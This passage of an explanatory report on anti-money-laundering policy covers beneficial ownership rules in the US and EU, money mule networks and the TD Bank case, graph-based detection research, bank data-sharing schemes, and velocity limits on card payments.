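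The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an earlier version of the bill in June 2023 (Institute for Justice, *House Judiciary Committee Moves Forfeiture Reform Forward*, 2023). Sponsors introduced the new bill on February 20, 2026, and it went to four committees that day. BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action in August.

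## Finding the owner behind the account: beneficial ownership rules since 2016

The Taxpayer First Act requires the IRS to look for everyone with an ownership interest in money it has seized. A bank that adds up deposits needs to identify the owner much earlier, but when the customer is a company, the name on the account does not show who ultimately owns or controls the company. That person is called the beneficial owner, and since May 2018 US banks have had to ask who it is. Congress created a national database of owners in 2021, but the Treasury has since exempted almost every company from it.

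### Three companies and one owner

Suppose Elena owns all of a car wash, 60 percent of a bakery and 20 percent of a vending machine business. All three have accounts at the same bank. On Tuesday, a different employee from each company deposits $8,000 in cash.

| Identity key | Deposits added together | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Company | None | $8,000 |
| Anyone who owns at least 25 percent | Car wash and bakery | $16,000 |
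| Anyone who owns any share | All three | $24,000 |

Each total is correct for its key. As with Mr. Smith's businesses, common ownership alone would not require the bank to report the $16,000. But without Elena's name, the bank has little reason to ask whether the car wash and the bakery are really one business, or whether someone is splitting cash between them to avoid a report.

If each company used a different bank, no bank could calculate a total above $8,000, however carefully it checked its own customers. An investigator with a national list of owners could look up Elena and find her companies. The list would not show the deposits, so the investigator would still have to get those records from the banks.

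### The ownership test and the control test

FinCEN dealt with the first of these problems in its *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), usually called the CDD Rule. Before the rule, some institutions identified the owners of every corporate customer, while others did so only for certain customers or when they became suspicious. Banks with strict procedures worried about losing customers to less strict competitors. The rule set a common minimum for all institutions, and FinCEN told them to use the ownership information when adding up cash for currency transaction reports (CTRs).

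The rule applies to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and some firms that deal in futures and commodities. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains its two tests. Under the ownership test, the institution must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. A company therefore has one to five beneficial owners under the rule, because at most four people can each own a quarter of it.

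Indirect ownership takes some arithmetic. For each chain of companies between a person and the customer, the bank multiplies the shares along the chain, and then it adds up the results:

s = Σ (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ),

where s is the person's total share and each h is the fraction of one company that the person or company before it in the chain owns.

FinCEN gives an example in which two companies each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 percent of Company A and Betty owns 40 percent. Betty, Carl and Diane own equal thirds of Company B. Allan's share of the customer is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 percent. Betty has 20 percent through Company A and 16⅔ percent through Company B, for a total of 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane have only 16⅔ percent each, so the bank has to identify Allan and Betty but not Carl or Diane.

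If five siblings each own 20 percent of a company, none of them meets the ownership test, and the bank has to record only the one person who runs it. Multiplying stakes through a chain of companies can also miss someone with a lot of influence. A woman who owns 51 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer has a calculated share of 20.4 percent, although she may decide how the holding company votes its entire 40 percent.

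In the example of the three companies, the bank would not have to record Elena as an owner of the vending business unless she also ran it. A bank may set a threshold below 25 percent for riskier customers, but FinCEN does not require this. It accepts that monitoring the account more closely may be more useful than collecting the names of minor shareholders.

### Who supplies the names

The bank gets the beneficial owners' names from whoever opens the account for the company, who need not be an owner. That person can fill in FinCEN's certification form or provide the same information in another way. The bank collects each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and government identification number, then verifies their identity, for which a photocopy of a driver's license can be enough.

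This verifies that Betty exists, but not that she owns 36⅔ percent of the customer. The bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure and may rely on what the company's representative says, unless the bank knows facts that reasonably call the information into question. FinCEN forbids companies from naming a "nominee" or "straw man" in place of the real owner, but a bank that receives a plausible name and a valid license may have no way of noticing that a company has done so.

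FinCEN estimated that the 2016 rule would cost between $148 million and $287 million a year. Requiring banks to trace every shareholding themselves would have cost much more. FinCEN could not quantify the rule's benefits, so it calculated that a 0.6 percent reduction in illicit activity would cover even the higher estimate. The Treasury believed the rule would achieve more than that, but the calculation is not evidence that it did.

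### The national database and the exemption of 2025

In most of the United States, people can form a company without telling the state who owns it, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. Like the bank rule, the Act counts anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company as a beneficial owner, but it also covers everyone with substantial control of the company, while the bank rule asks for only one such person.

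The Act kept the database closed to the public. FinCEN could share its contents with regulators, with federal, state, local and tribal law enforcement, and, through federal agencies, with foreign authorities. Banks could see a company's entry only with the company's consent. FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024, and most companies had until January 1, 2025, to file.

Two federal courts in Texas paused these deadlines in December 2024 and January 2025. The Supreme Court then lifted the first pause, and the judge in the second case later lifted the other. But in March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting all US companies from reporting. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file, but did not have to name owners who were US persons.

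The exemption covered about 99 percent of the 32.5 million companies that had been subject to the Act. GAO estimates that about 124,000 remain, and cites FinCEN's estimate that about 20,000 would file in the first year. Elena's three companies would all be exempt if she had formed them in the United States.

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will also delete the information that US persons had already reported. Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues explain in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* that companies will not receive individual confirmation, but FinCEN will announce on its website when it has finished. FinCEN does not expect to delete information from filings made more than 180 days after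 the rule's publication, which would be after February 10, 2027.

On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules. They argue that FinCEN effectively rewrote the Act by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They also want to stop the deletion, which they say would violate federal recordkeeping rules and could deprive investigators of useful information.

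### Why agencies stopped searching

GAO's June 2026 review shows how little the government had used the database. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot program. They made 836 searches in September 2024, 260 in October and only eight in March 2025. Searches rose to 317 in September 2025 but had fallen to 80 by March 2026. The monthly figures add up to 3,724 searches over 22 months, in a database that held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026.

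FinCEN officials attributed the decline to the lawsuits, changes in the program and the interim rule. These explain the very low figures of early 2025 better than they explain the first drop. Searches fell by more than two thirds in October 2024, two months before the first Texas court paused the deadlines. September may have been an unusual month. The agencies averaged about 150 searches a month from June to August 2024, compared with 78 in the first three months of 2026.

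Three agencies also left the pilot. The Postal Inspection Service and IRS Criminal Investigation ended their agreements in June and July 2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026. Officials said the first two might return, depending on the final rule. That rule has since removed the companies US investigators are most likely to want to look up.

The low numbers are only weak evidence that investigators did not need the information. The pilot began before most companies had to file, and the government announced the exemption a few months after the original deadline. Most potential users never got access. FinCEN was processing requests from 22 more federal agencies in August 2025, but by the end of March 2026 it had signed an agreement with only one, a Treasury office that deals with investment security. It had also postponed access for state and local police.

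GAO found fewer problems with how FinCEN protected the information. FinCEN checks a sample of the agencies' searches each month for signs of misuse, such as a search unrelated to its stated reason, and had reported no violations. But it had not specified in its procedures which kinds of violation would lead it to suspend or end an agency's access, or how it would do so. Officials first said they preferred to decide case by case during the pilot, then said in March 2026 that they were writing procedures. FinCEN had also not given a date for finishing its audits of four agencies, one of which had not yet answered its questionnaire.

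The Act also required FinCEN to start revising the CDD Rule, which covers banks, by January 2025 to bring it into line with the new reporting system. GAO found that FinCEN had not begun that rulemaking by June 1, 2026, although FinCEN described an order it had issued in February as part of the work.

### What the November 2026 proposal changes

Now that the national database no longer covers US companies, the information that banks collect matters more. FinCEN proposed changes to the CDD Rule on November 17, 2026, and published them two days later. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) described the proposal as relief from repeated checks. Two days after that article, EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) reported that banks "would have to collect information" to verify owners, though banks have had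 to do this since 2018.

The proposal loosens some requirements and tightens others. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies three changes. The first would make permanent the order that FinCEN issued in February 2026. Under that order, a bank identifies a company's owners when the company opens its first account, instead of each time it opens another. The bank must identify them again if it learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or if its own risk procedures call for it.

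The second change would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. The third would bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. The IRS issues these numbers to people who must file US tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

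None of these changes alters the 25 percent test or requires a bank to investigate who really owns a company. The relief should save work without weakening aggregation much, because each of Elena's companies would still have to name its owners when it first became a customer. But if she later bought the rest of the vending business, the bank might not find out. Under the 2016 rule, the bank would at least have asked again when the company opened its next account.

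The other two changes implement an executive order that, among other things, links unlawful immigration to financial crime. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, because Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine why they asked for this information and whether any of it went to immigration enforcement.

### Public registers in the European Union

The EU has used national registers since a 2015 directive required every member state to keep one. A second directive, in 2018, opened them to the general public, so anyone could look up a company's owner.

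The EU's Court of Justice struck down public access to ownership registers on November 22, 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg, *WM* and *Sovim*. Owners had argued that publication exposed them to dangers such as kidnapping and blackmail. The Court held that open access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection and went further than strictly necessary to fight money laundering. It did not object to the registers themselves, or to access for the authorities and for banks checking their customers. It also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information.

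A 2024 directive based new rules on that idea. Authorities have direct access to ownership information, while journalists, researchers and civil society groups can apply for it. Once one country has recognized an applicant's interest, the others should generally accept it. Member states had until July 10, 2026, to write these access rules into national law. From July 2027, the regulation that requires firms to combine linked transactions will also set a common threshold of 25 percent ownership. The European Commission can then lower the threshold for riskier types of company, generally to 15 percent or less.

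### False names and the limits of privacy

The argument for disclosure is strongest where criminals use companies to separate their names from their money. FinCEN's 2016 rule cites a New York indictment of 34 alleged members of Russian-American crime groups, accused of moving millions of dollars in gambling proceeds through shell companies in Cyprus and the United States. A shell company has little or no business of its own, so an investigator may learn nothing from its account unless someone has recorded who owns the company.

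Registers also contain false information. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, found in 2018 that the United Kingdom's public register listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two. At the time, the registrar had little power to question what companies filed. Since November 2025, the UK has been introducing compulsory identity checks for owners. These should catch invented people and young children, but not a real adult who has agreed to stand in for someone else.

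To catch some of these errors, EU law requires banks to report discrepancies between the register and what they know about a customer. This works only if the company has given the register and the bank different answers, so it misses an owner who names the same stand-in to both.

Public access also helps to expose errors. Global Witness could analyze the British register only because it was open. The Luxembourg ruling took that benefit away, though access for journalists and researchers may restore much of it. The ruling is a much weaker argument for the US exemption, because the American database was never public and the Court left the authorities' access in place. A better argument for the exemption is that it spares millions of small businesses from filing, most of which have done nothing wrong. But companies had to report only a few facts about each owner, and the number of reports already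 filed was about half the number of covered companies.

Law enforcement officials told FinCEN before the 2016 rule that even a lie about ownership can help investigators prove unlawful intent and find accomplices. Deleting US persons' information from the national database would remove false entries along with true ones. Banks must still keep the ownership records they collect, but investigators have to know which bank holds a record before they can request it.

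## Transactions spread over many people and banks: smurfs and money mule networks

Ownership records help a bank connect companies that belong to the same person, but not accounts that belong to people with no recorded connection to each other. Suppose ten people each deposit $4,000 in cash for one organiser, each at a different bank. The total for each person and each bank is $4,000. Only the organiser's total, $40,000, is above $10,000, and no bank can calculate it. A single bank that took all ten deposits would have to file a currency transaction report (CTR) for that total, but only if it knew that they were all for the organiser.

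### From cash couriers to mule accounts

In the 1980s, US investigators called people who split up cash deposits for someone else "smurfs", after the small blue cartoon characters. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1989 law review article that treated smurfing as a consequence of the Bank Secrecy Act. Waldemar Ratzlaf did something similar on a small scale when he gave three other people cash to buy checks.

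A smurf in this older sense carries cash, while a money mule provides a bank account. The mule receives a transfer and passes most of it on. Because no cash changes hands, the CTR rule doesn't apply, whatever the amount. Recruiters promise quick earnings to people who are young or short of money, and some mules are victims whose accounts criminals have hacked. The account is in the mule's name, so the bank's identity checks lead to the mule rather than the organiser.

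Each mule expects a fee and may disappear with the money. Deprez and colleagues argue that this discourages organisers from using long chains of mules, although they accept that such chains exist.

Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that an international operation in 2023 had identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests. The counts of mules and recruiters are minimums because they include only people the police and banks found.

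### The man missing from TD Bank's reports

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate CTRs and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion and found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

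The largest of three laundering networks at TD Bank belonged to Da Ying Sze, whom employees knew as David. According to *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), the Department of Justice's criminal charge against the bank, he moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He deposited cash into accounts in other people's names, then quickly moved it out by wire and official bank check. On July 21, 2020, he handled $372,000 in cash at a Manhattan branch while the account holder sat in the background, and another $290,000 at a different branch.

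These deposits were far above $10,000, so Sze was not trying to avoid CTRs. The bank filed the reports, but employees usually named only the account holder, whose details the bank's system had already filled in. From June 2019 to February 2021, the bank filed 564 CTRs, covering nearly $413 million, that did not identify Sze as the person who made the transactions. Only 20 reports on the network gave any sign of his involvement. The total kept for the person who hands over the cash is meant for this situation, but it works only if someone records that person's name.

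Many employees saw what was happening. One branch manager told his superiors that it was "getting out of hand" and that tellers were uncomfortable. When an employee asked in February 2021 how the activity could not be money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Sze also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

Warnings reached the compliance department but had little effect. Reports in 2020 repeatedly flagged companies in the network for unusual purchases of bank checks. Their only recipient, an executive, did not read them carefully because she assumed others were getting them too. The team that handled referrals from branches was understaffed, and in August 2020 it began telling branches to stop sending repeat referrals about certain customers, including Sze's network. Some employees concluded that the bank had accepted the risk.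 The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the network, but they left out Sze and about 30 percent of the suspicious activity.

The automated system should have caught more, but in 2011 the bank had switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and turn them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. One of those rules would have generated about 271 alerts on Sze's business accounts and 161 on the main account of a supposed jewelry business, which deposited more than $122 million in cash. The jewelry network then moved about $120 million to its other TD accounts without triggering an alert, because the bank did not monitor transfers between TD accounts. From January 2018 to April 2024, the system left 92 percent of the bank's transactions by number, and 74 percent by value, unmonitored.

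Some of the rules that were running had the wrong settings. TD added payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing rules, which then flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules covered payments that, according to the Department of Justice, "effectively could not occur".

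The third scheme is closest to the problem of many small transactions. Networks paid money into accounts in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, with the help of five bank employees who took bribes. An internal team identified the pattern in 2019 and recommended changes, but the bank dropped proposed changes partly because they might inconvenience customers. In 2021 customers made 675,570 withdrawals in Colombia from 12,227 TD accounts, averaging about $225 each. These withdrawals totaled $151.8 million, up from $28.6 million in 2018, though not all of them were necessarily criminal.

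TD already had the records and, in many cases, employees who understood them, so a better detection method would not have solved most of these problems. The case is stronger evidence for spending enough on monitoring the data a bank already has than for sharing data between banks. But more than a quarter of the roughly $653 million that Sze laundered did not go through TD.

### Scoring an account by its neighbours

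Payments through a network of mules may form a recognisable pattern even when each payment looks ordinary. In a "scatter-gather" pattern, one account pays several mules, who all pay the same destination. In a "gather-scatter" pattern, money from many accounts collects in one account and then goes out to many others. Researchers represent accounts as points and payments as links between them, then search for these patterns.

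GARG-AML, the method Deprez and colleagues propose, scores each account on its "second-order neighbourhood", which consists of the accounts it has dealt with directly, the accounts those have dealt with, and all the links among them. In a pure mule pattern, every direct counterparty is linked to the same accounts two steps away. There are no links among the direct counterparties or among the accounts two steps away.

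Let n be the number of direct counterparties and p the number of accounts exactly two steps away. Let a be the share of the np possible links between these groups that exist. Let b be the share of possible links among the direct counterparties, and c the share among the accounts two steps away. With the paper's formula rewritten in these terms, the score is

a − [n(n − 1)b + p(p − 1)c] / [n(n − 1) + p(p − 1)].

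The score rises when the two groups are closely linked to each other and falls when there are links within either group. It ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives the score of account A in three small networks.

| Payments | Links between groups (a) | Links among direct counterparties (b) | Links two steps away (c) | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B, C and D, who each pay E | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | None possible | 1 |
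| The same, but B also pays C | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | None possible | 0.67 |
| A pays B, C and D; B and C pay E, but D pays F | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.5 |

In the first network, the mules also score 1. B's direct counterparties are A and E, C and D are two steps away, and all four possible links between these two pairs exist. An ordinary account in one of the paper's examples scored about −0.06.

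Another version of the score uses the direction of each payment. It generally did worse, even though direction should help because mule money mostly flows one way. The directed score works well for the sender but gives a mule in a perfect pattern only 0 or 0.18, depending on how the average is calculated. This is a serious flaw because most of the accounts in such a pattern belong to mules.

An investigator can see why an account has a high score, which helps when the bank has to explain its suspicion in a SAR. But a lawful business can produce the same shape. If a firm pays three workers who all rent from the same landlord, those payments alone would give the firm a score of 1, though the workers' other payments would usually lower it. GARG-AML ignores amounts and dates, so it cannot use the fact that a tenant pays part of a salary in rent each month, while a mule quickly passes on nearly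 everything.

### How well the score works

Deprez and colleagues tested the method by adding mule patterns to 66 random networks that started with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 accounts. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen laundering account above a randomly chosen innocent one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. The undirected GARG-AML score averaged 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for FlowScope and 37 percent for AutoAudit, two earlier methods. AutoAudit's average was low partly because the researchers counted its result as zero whenever it ran out of time or memory.

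Adding a decision tree, which learns simple rules from labelled examples, raised GARG-AML's result to 89 percent. The tree uses an account's score and its neighbours' scores and number of links. When the researchers gave the role of mule to accounts that already had ordinary payments, the basic score achieved only 41 percent, which is worse than guessing, and the tree achieved 74 percent. This is an important weakness because recruiters use real people's accounts.

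The researchers also used two datasets from an IBM simulator. The smaller has about 515,000 accounts and 5 million transactions, and the larger has about 2 million accounts and 176 million transactions. In the table, an account counts as laundering if more than 10 percent of its transactions were part of any laundering scheme. GraphSAGE is a neural network that learns from labelled examples.

| Method | Correct ranking, smaller dataset | Correct ranking, larger dataset | Launderers among the 1,000 highest scores, smaller dataset |
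|---|---|---|---|
| FlowScope | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4 |
| GARG-AML, undirected score | 61.2% | 55.1% | 16 |
| GARG-AML, directed score with boosted trees | 80.0% | 81.8% | 144 |
| GraphSAGE, links only | 77.5% | 76.9% | 40 |
| GraphSAGE, links and transaction details | 96.8% | 96.9% | 717 |

GraphSAGE did far better when it was given details such as the amounts and number of payments, so a bank that looked only at the shape of a network would miss much of the evidence. The comparison favours GraphSAGE somewhat, because GARG-AML looks for mule patterns and the table includes other kinds of laundering. It is also harder for an investigator to see how GraphSAGE reaches its results.

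GARG-AML keeps its calculations manageable by first dividing the network into groups and discarding the links between them. This can destroy the pattern the method is meant to detect. On the smaller IBM dataset, it removed only 4 percent of the links in scatter-gather schemes but 57 percent of those in gather-scatter schemes.

### A method from 2026 and the limits of synthetic data

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) uses amounts and timing as well as shape. Its method, ExSTraQt, estimates how much of the money leaving an account continues through later accounts, and how many accounts it reaches. It combines these estimates with information about the surrounding network and how unusual each account is, then uses boosted decision trees to classify individual transactions. Tariq and Hassani, both affiliated with ING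 Bank, suggest running it periodically to correct the alerts from a bank's existing rules.

The F1 score is high only if a method finds most of the laundering and most of its alerts are correct. On a small IBM dataset in which about 1 in 1,000 transactions was laundering, ExSTraQt had an F1 score of 79 percent, compared with 76 percent for FraudGT, a recent neural network. On a dataset where laundering was half as common, ExSTraQt's score fell to 43 percent, and it found only 31 percent of the laundering transactions. FraudGT scored 47 percent on that dataset, but the two methods split the data differently for training and testing. With FraudGT's split, ExSTraQt scored 45 percent.

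When Tariq and Hassani gave the model only the basic details of each transaction, it scored zero on the dataset with less laundering. Adding information about the network of accounts around each sender and recipient raised the score to 42 percent, close to the full method's result.

Synthetic data make such comparisons possible because the simulator's designers know which transactions are laundering. A real bank knows only about the cases it has caught, so a model trained on its records may learn to find more cases like those. Synthetic data also let researchers publish their tests without exposing customers.

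But the simulator contains only the laundering schemes its designers thought of, and simulated criminals do not change their behaviour when a bank installs a new detector. The smaller IBM dataset also has 30,528 banks with a median of four clients each, which does not resemble a real banking system. These results can help a bank choose which methods to try, but they can't be used to predict how many real mules it would catch. Tariq and Hassani also included one real dataset, of payments on the Ethereum blockchain, where ExSTraQt scored 67 percent. Its labels identify accounts involved in phishing, so this test doesn't directly measure how well ExSTraQt detects laundering.

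### Sharing suspicions in the United States and Singapore

However good a detection method is, it can only use the payment records available to it. Deprez and colleagues calculated that the largest bank in the smaller IBM dataset could see, on average, 7 percent of the accounts in its clients' second-order neighbourhoods. If the 50 largest banks pooled their records, they could see 42 percent.

US banks can exchange some of the missing information under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. A safe harbour protects them from being sued for doing so. Participation is voluntary, and a bank may not reveal that it has filed a SAR.

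Singapore has a more organised system called COSMIC. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. Once a corporate customer shows enough warning signs, the banks can use COSMIC to request or provide information about that customer, or to warn each other. COSMIC initially focused on the misuse of companies and trade finance and on the financing of weapons proliferation, so it was not designed mainly to find individual money mules.

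Both systems protect privacy by limiting what banks share and when, but a bank generally needs some reason for suspicion before using either one. In the example of ten people with $4,000 each, the ten banks might each see nothing suspicious. To find that network from the payments alone, someone would have to look at many people's transactions before suspecting any of those people.

### The Dutch attempt at joint monitoring

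In 2020, five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to analyse their business customers' payments together, with names and other identifying details replaced by codes. The Dutch government proposed a law that would have allowed much broader joint monitoring, including of private individuals. In 2022 the country's data protection authority objected that the law would make mass surveillance by banks possible.

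EU law then narrowed what banks could share. Regulation 2024/1624, which also requires firms to combine linked transactions, allows banks to form partnerships to share information, but mainly about higher-risk customers. Finding unknown networks requires data on ordinary customers too, because banks do not know in advance which of them are mules. In 2024 the Dutch banks decided to wind down their joint monitoring.

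### What Project Aurora measured

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, tested whether technology could reduce this conflict. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) used synthetic payments with laundering schemes hidden among them. The data covered 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

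The project compared ordinary monitoring rules, applied at each bank separately, with machine learning under four ways of cooperating. To protect privacy, banks encrypted account identifiers and added random errors to payment data before sharing the results. In "federated learning", each participant trains a shared model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

| Arrangement | What participants share | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
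|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at each bank | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| National pool | Protected payment data within each country | About 60% | Slightly under 80% |
| International pool | Protected payment data across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools with federated learning | Protected data within countries, model changes across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between banks | Model changes only | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |

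BIS reports that cooperation could detect up to three times as many launderers, but its comparison both pools data and replaces simple rules with machine learning. Without any data sharing, machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. With unprotected data from every country, the best model found about 80 percent of launderers. By these figures, roughly half of the improvement comes from better models at each bank, and the rest from pooling.

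Pooling was most useful for revealing how accounts were connected. Federated learning between banks found many individual launderers, but because each bank still analysed only its own payments, it could miss the connections between them that an investigator needs to find the organiser.

Deprez and colleagues found no similar gain from pooling. Among clients of the 50 largest banks in the IBM data, the undirected GARG-AML score ranked accounts correctly about 67 percent of the time, whether it used those banks' records or the entire network. The difference may come partly from the method and partly from the data, since many schemes in the IBM data involve only one step, which a bank can already see, while Aurora's designers included complex schemes that crossed several institutions. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on how real networks operate, which can't be determined from synthetic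 data.

Aurora's privacy protection was also incomplete. The project first tried to encrypt all the payment data so that calculations could still be run on it, but the encrypted data were too large to process. It then adopted a compromise, under which someone with the decryption key could still identify a customer. Outsiders might also identify people by combining the altered payment data with other information, or reconstruct some of the original data from the changes to a shared model.

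The Dutch authority objects that banks would monitor everyone to find a few criminals, and better encryption would not answer that objection. A shared system could also make each false alarm more harmful, even if there were fewer of them. If one bank wrongly suspects a student of being a mule and closes her account, she can go to another bank, but a shared warning could leave her without any account.

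The case for pooling everyone's payments is therefore still unproven. Pooling would intrude heavily on privacy, and Aurora measured its benefit only on synthetic data. BIS itself called for long trials with real payments, run alongside existing systems. In July 2025 it was asking for examples of such technology in use, according to its *Project Aurora* page. *Project Hertha* (2025), by BIS and the Bank of England, explored a less intrusive approach, which looks for criminal patterns in a payment system using as few data points as possible.

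## Velocity limits on payments

With a velocity limit, a bank checks the number or total value of a customer's recent payments before it approves the next one. This lets the bank act before the money moves, whereas banks that look for money mules usually find them afterwards. The limits are usually aimed at thieves, who have to use a stolen card before the owner notices and cancels it.

### The check before approval

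When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal normally sends a request to the bank that issued the card. The bank looks up the totals it keeps for that card, adds the new payment and compares the results with its limits. It can then approve the payment, refuse it or ask for a PIN. If it approves the payment, it updates the totals before considering another request.

All of this happens while the customer waits at the till, whereas a bank can add up the cash for a currency transaction report (CTR) days later. Unlike a report, a velocity limit caps the loss even if nobody investigates.

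### Cards, accounts, devices and merchants

Payment firms often keep several totals for the same payment, because different frauds show up under different identity keys.

| Identity key | What a firm might count | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Payments and spending in the past hour or day | Someone spending quickly on a stolen card |
| Account | Money leaving by any card or transfer | A thief emptying an account they have taken over |
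| Device | Different card numbers tried | Testing of stolen card numbers |
| Merchant | Payments, refusals and different cards | Testing aimed at one shop, or a dishonest shop charging stolen cards |

Criminals who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which ones still work, so they test them with small purchases. Suppose someone tries 200 cards on a charity's website for $1 each. No sensible per-card limit would stop a single $1 payment. A count of different cards per device would reach 200 if all the attempts came from one laptop, and a count of different cards per merchant would reach 200 even if the attempts came from many devices.

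Counting payment attempts by merchant also produces more false alarms, since a theater sees a similar surge when it starts selling tickets for a popular show. Counting declined payments helps a firm tell fraud from real sales, because many stolen card numbers no longer work.

### Four ways to keep a running total

In the table, a is the amount of the new payment, T is the limit and Δ is the time since the last update.

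| Method | Before the check | Approve if | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | If a new window has begun, set S to 0 | S + a ≤ T | S ← S + a |
| Sliding window | Drop payments that are at least W old; S is the sum of the rest | S + a ≤ T | Add the payment to the list |
| Token bucket | B ← min(C, B + rΔ) | a ≤ B | B ← B − a |
| Exponentially decaying total | D ← D × 2^(−Δ/h) | D + a ≤ T | D ← D + a |

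A fixed window resets to zero at set times, such as the start of each hour. A sliding window covers the period of length W just before each new payment. A token bucket is an allowance, B, that each payment reduces and that refills at a steady rate r up to a capacity C. In a decaying total, each payment's weight halves every h minutes.

Suppose a firm wants to limit a card to $100 an hour. Its bucket holds $100, starts full and refills at $100 an hour. Its decaying total halves every 30 minutes. The table shows how each method handles the same five payments. Each figure in the table is the total the firm compares with $100 or, for the bucket, the allowance available.

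| Payment | Fixed window | Sliding window | Token bucket | Decaying total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50, $60 | $60, approve | $60, approve | $100, approve | $60, approve |
| 9:55, $40 | $100, approve | $100, approve | $48, approve | $93, approve |
| 10:05, $60 | $60, approve | $160, refuse | $25, refuse | $134, refuse |
| 10:35, $40 | $100, approve | $140, refuse | $75, approve | $77, approve |
| 10:52, $60 | $160, refuse | $100, approve | $63, approve | $112, refuse |
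| Most approved within any one hour | $200 | $100 | $140 | $140 |

The fixed window lets through $200 in 45 minutes because the total resets to zero at 10:00. With any fixed window, a customer can spend the full limit just before the reset and again just after it.

Only the sliding window guarantees that no 60-minute period contains more than $100. The token bucket limits the long-run average to $100 an hour, but after a quiet spell a customer can spend the full $100 and then another $100 as the bucket refills over the next hour. A firm could prevent this with a $50 bucket that refills at $50 an hour, but it would then refuse every $60 payment. The decaying total allows even more at these settings, since after a quiet spell a customer could spend $100 at once and almost $139 more in small payments over the next hour.

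With a sliding window, the firm has to store every payment in the window, while each of the other methods needs only one number and a time. Many systems therefore use "hopping" windows, which are fixed windows that overlap. *Railgun* (2020), a paper on software for keeping such totals, shows how hopping windows can fail. Suppose a rule should trigger on the fifth payment within five minutes, and a new five-minute window starts every minute. If the first payment comes at 12:00:50 and the fifth at 12:05:40, they are less than five minutes apart, but no window contains both, so the rule does not trigger.

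Starting the windows closer together narrows the gap but requires more computation. If a new 30-day window starts every second, about 2.6 million windows overlap at any time. *Railgun* (2021), a later paper on the same system, reports that most software built for this kind of calculation crashes or slows badly when windows start very close together, and that the totals used to detect fraud can cover months or years. Railgun's designers had a reason to stress the faults of the alternatives, but arithmetic alone shows that the fifth payment can be missed.

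### The counter on the chip

Some terminals can approve a contactless payment without contacting the bank. They can't check the bank's totals when they do this, so the chip on the card keeps its own count.

In a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed payment rules for the EU, one bank says it splits its limit on contactless payments without a PIN into two parts. The card's chip applies one part to offline payments, and the bank's computer applies the other to online payments. If the whole limit is €150 and the chip's share is €50, the computer's share is €100, and the two can't together approve more than €150 even if they never exchange totals.

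The drawback is that a customer can use up one share while the other is untouched. At this bank, a customer who exceeded the offline share could have a payment declined with a standard message, with no explanation and no mention that the payment would still work with a PIN.

### Small payments without a PIN in the EU

EU law generally requires "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, which means customers have to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a card and a PIN, or a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) exempts small payments for convenience, subject to a velocity limit.

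| | Contactless payment in a shop | Remote payment, such as an online purchase |
|---|---|---|
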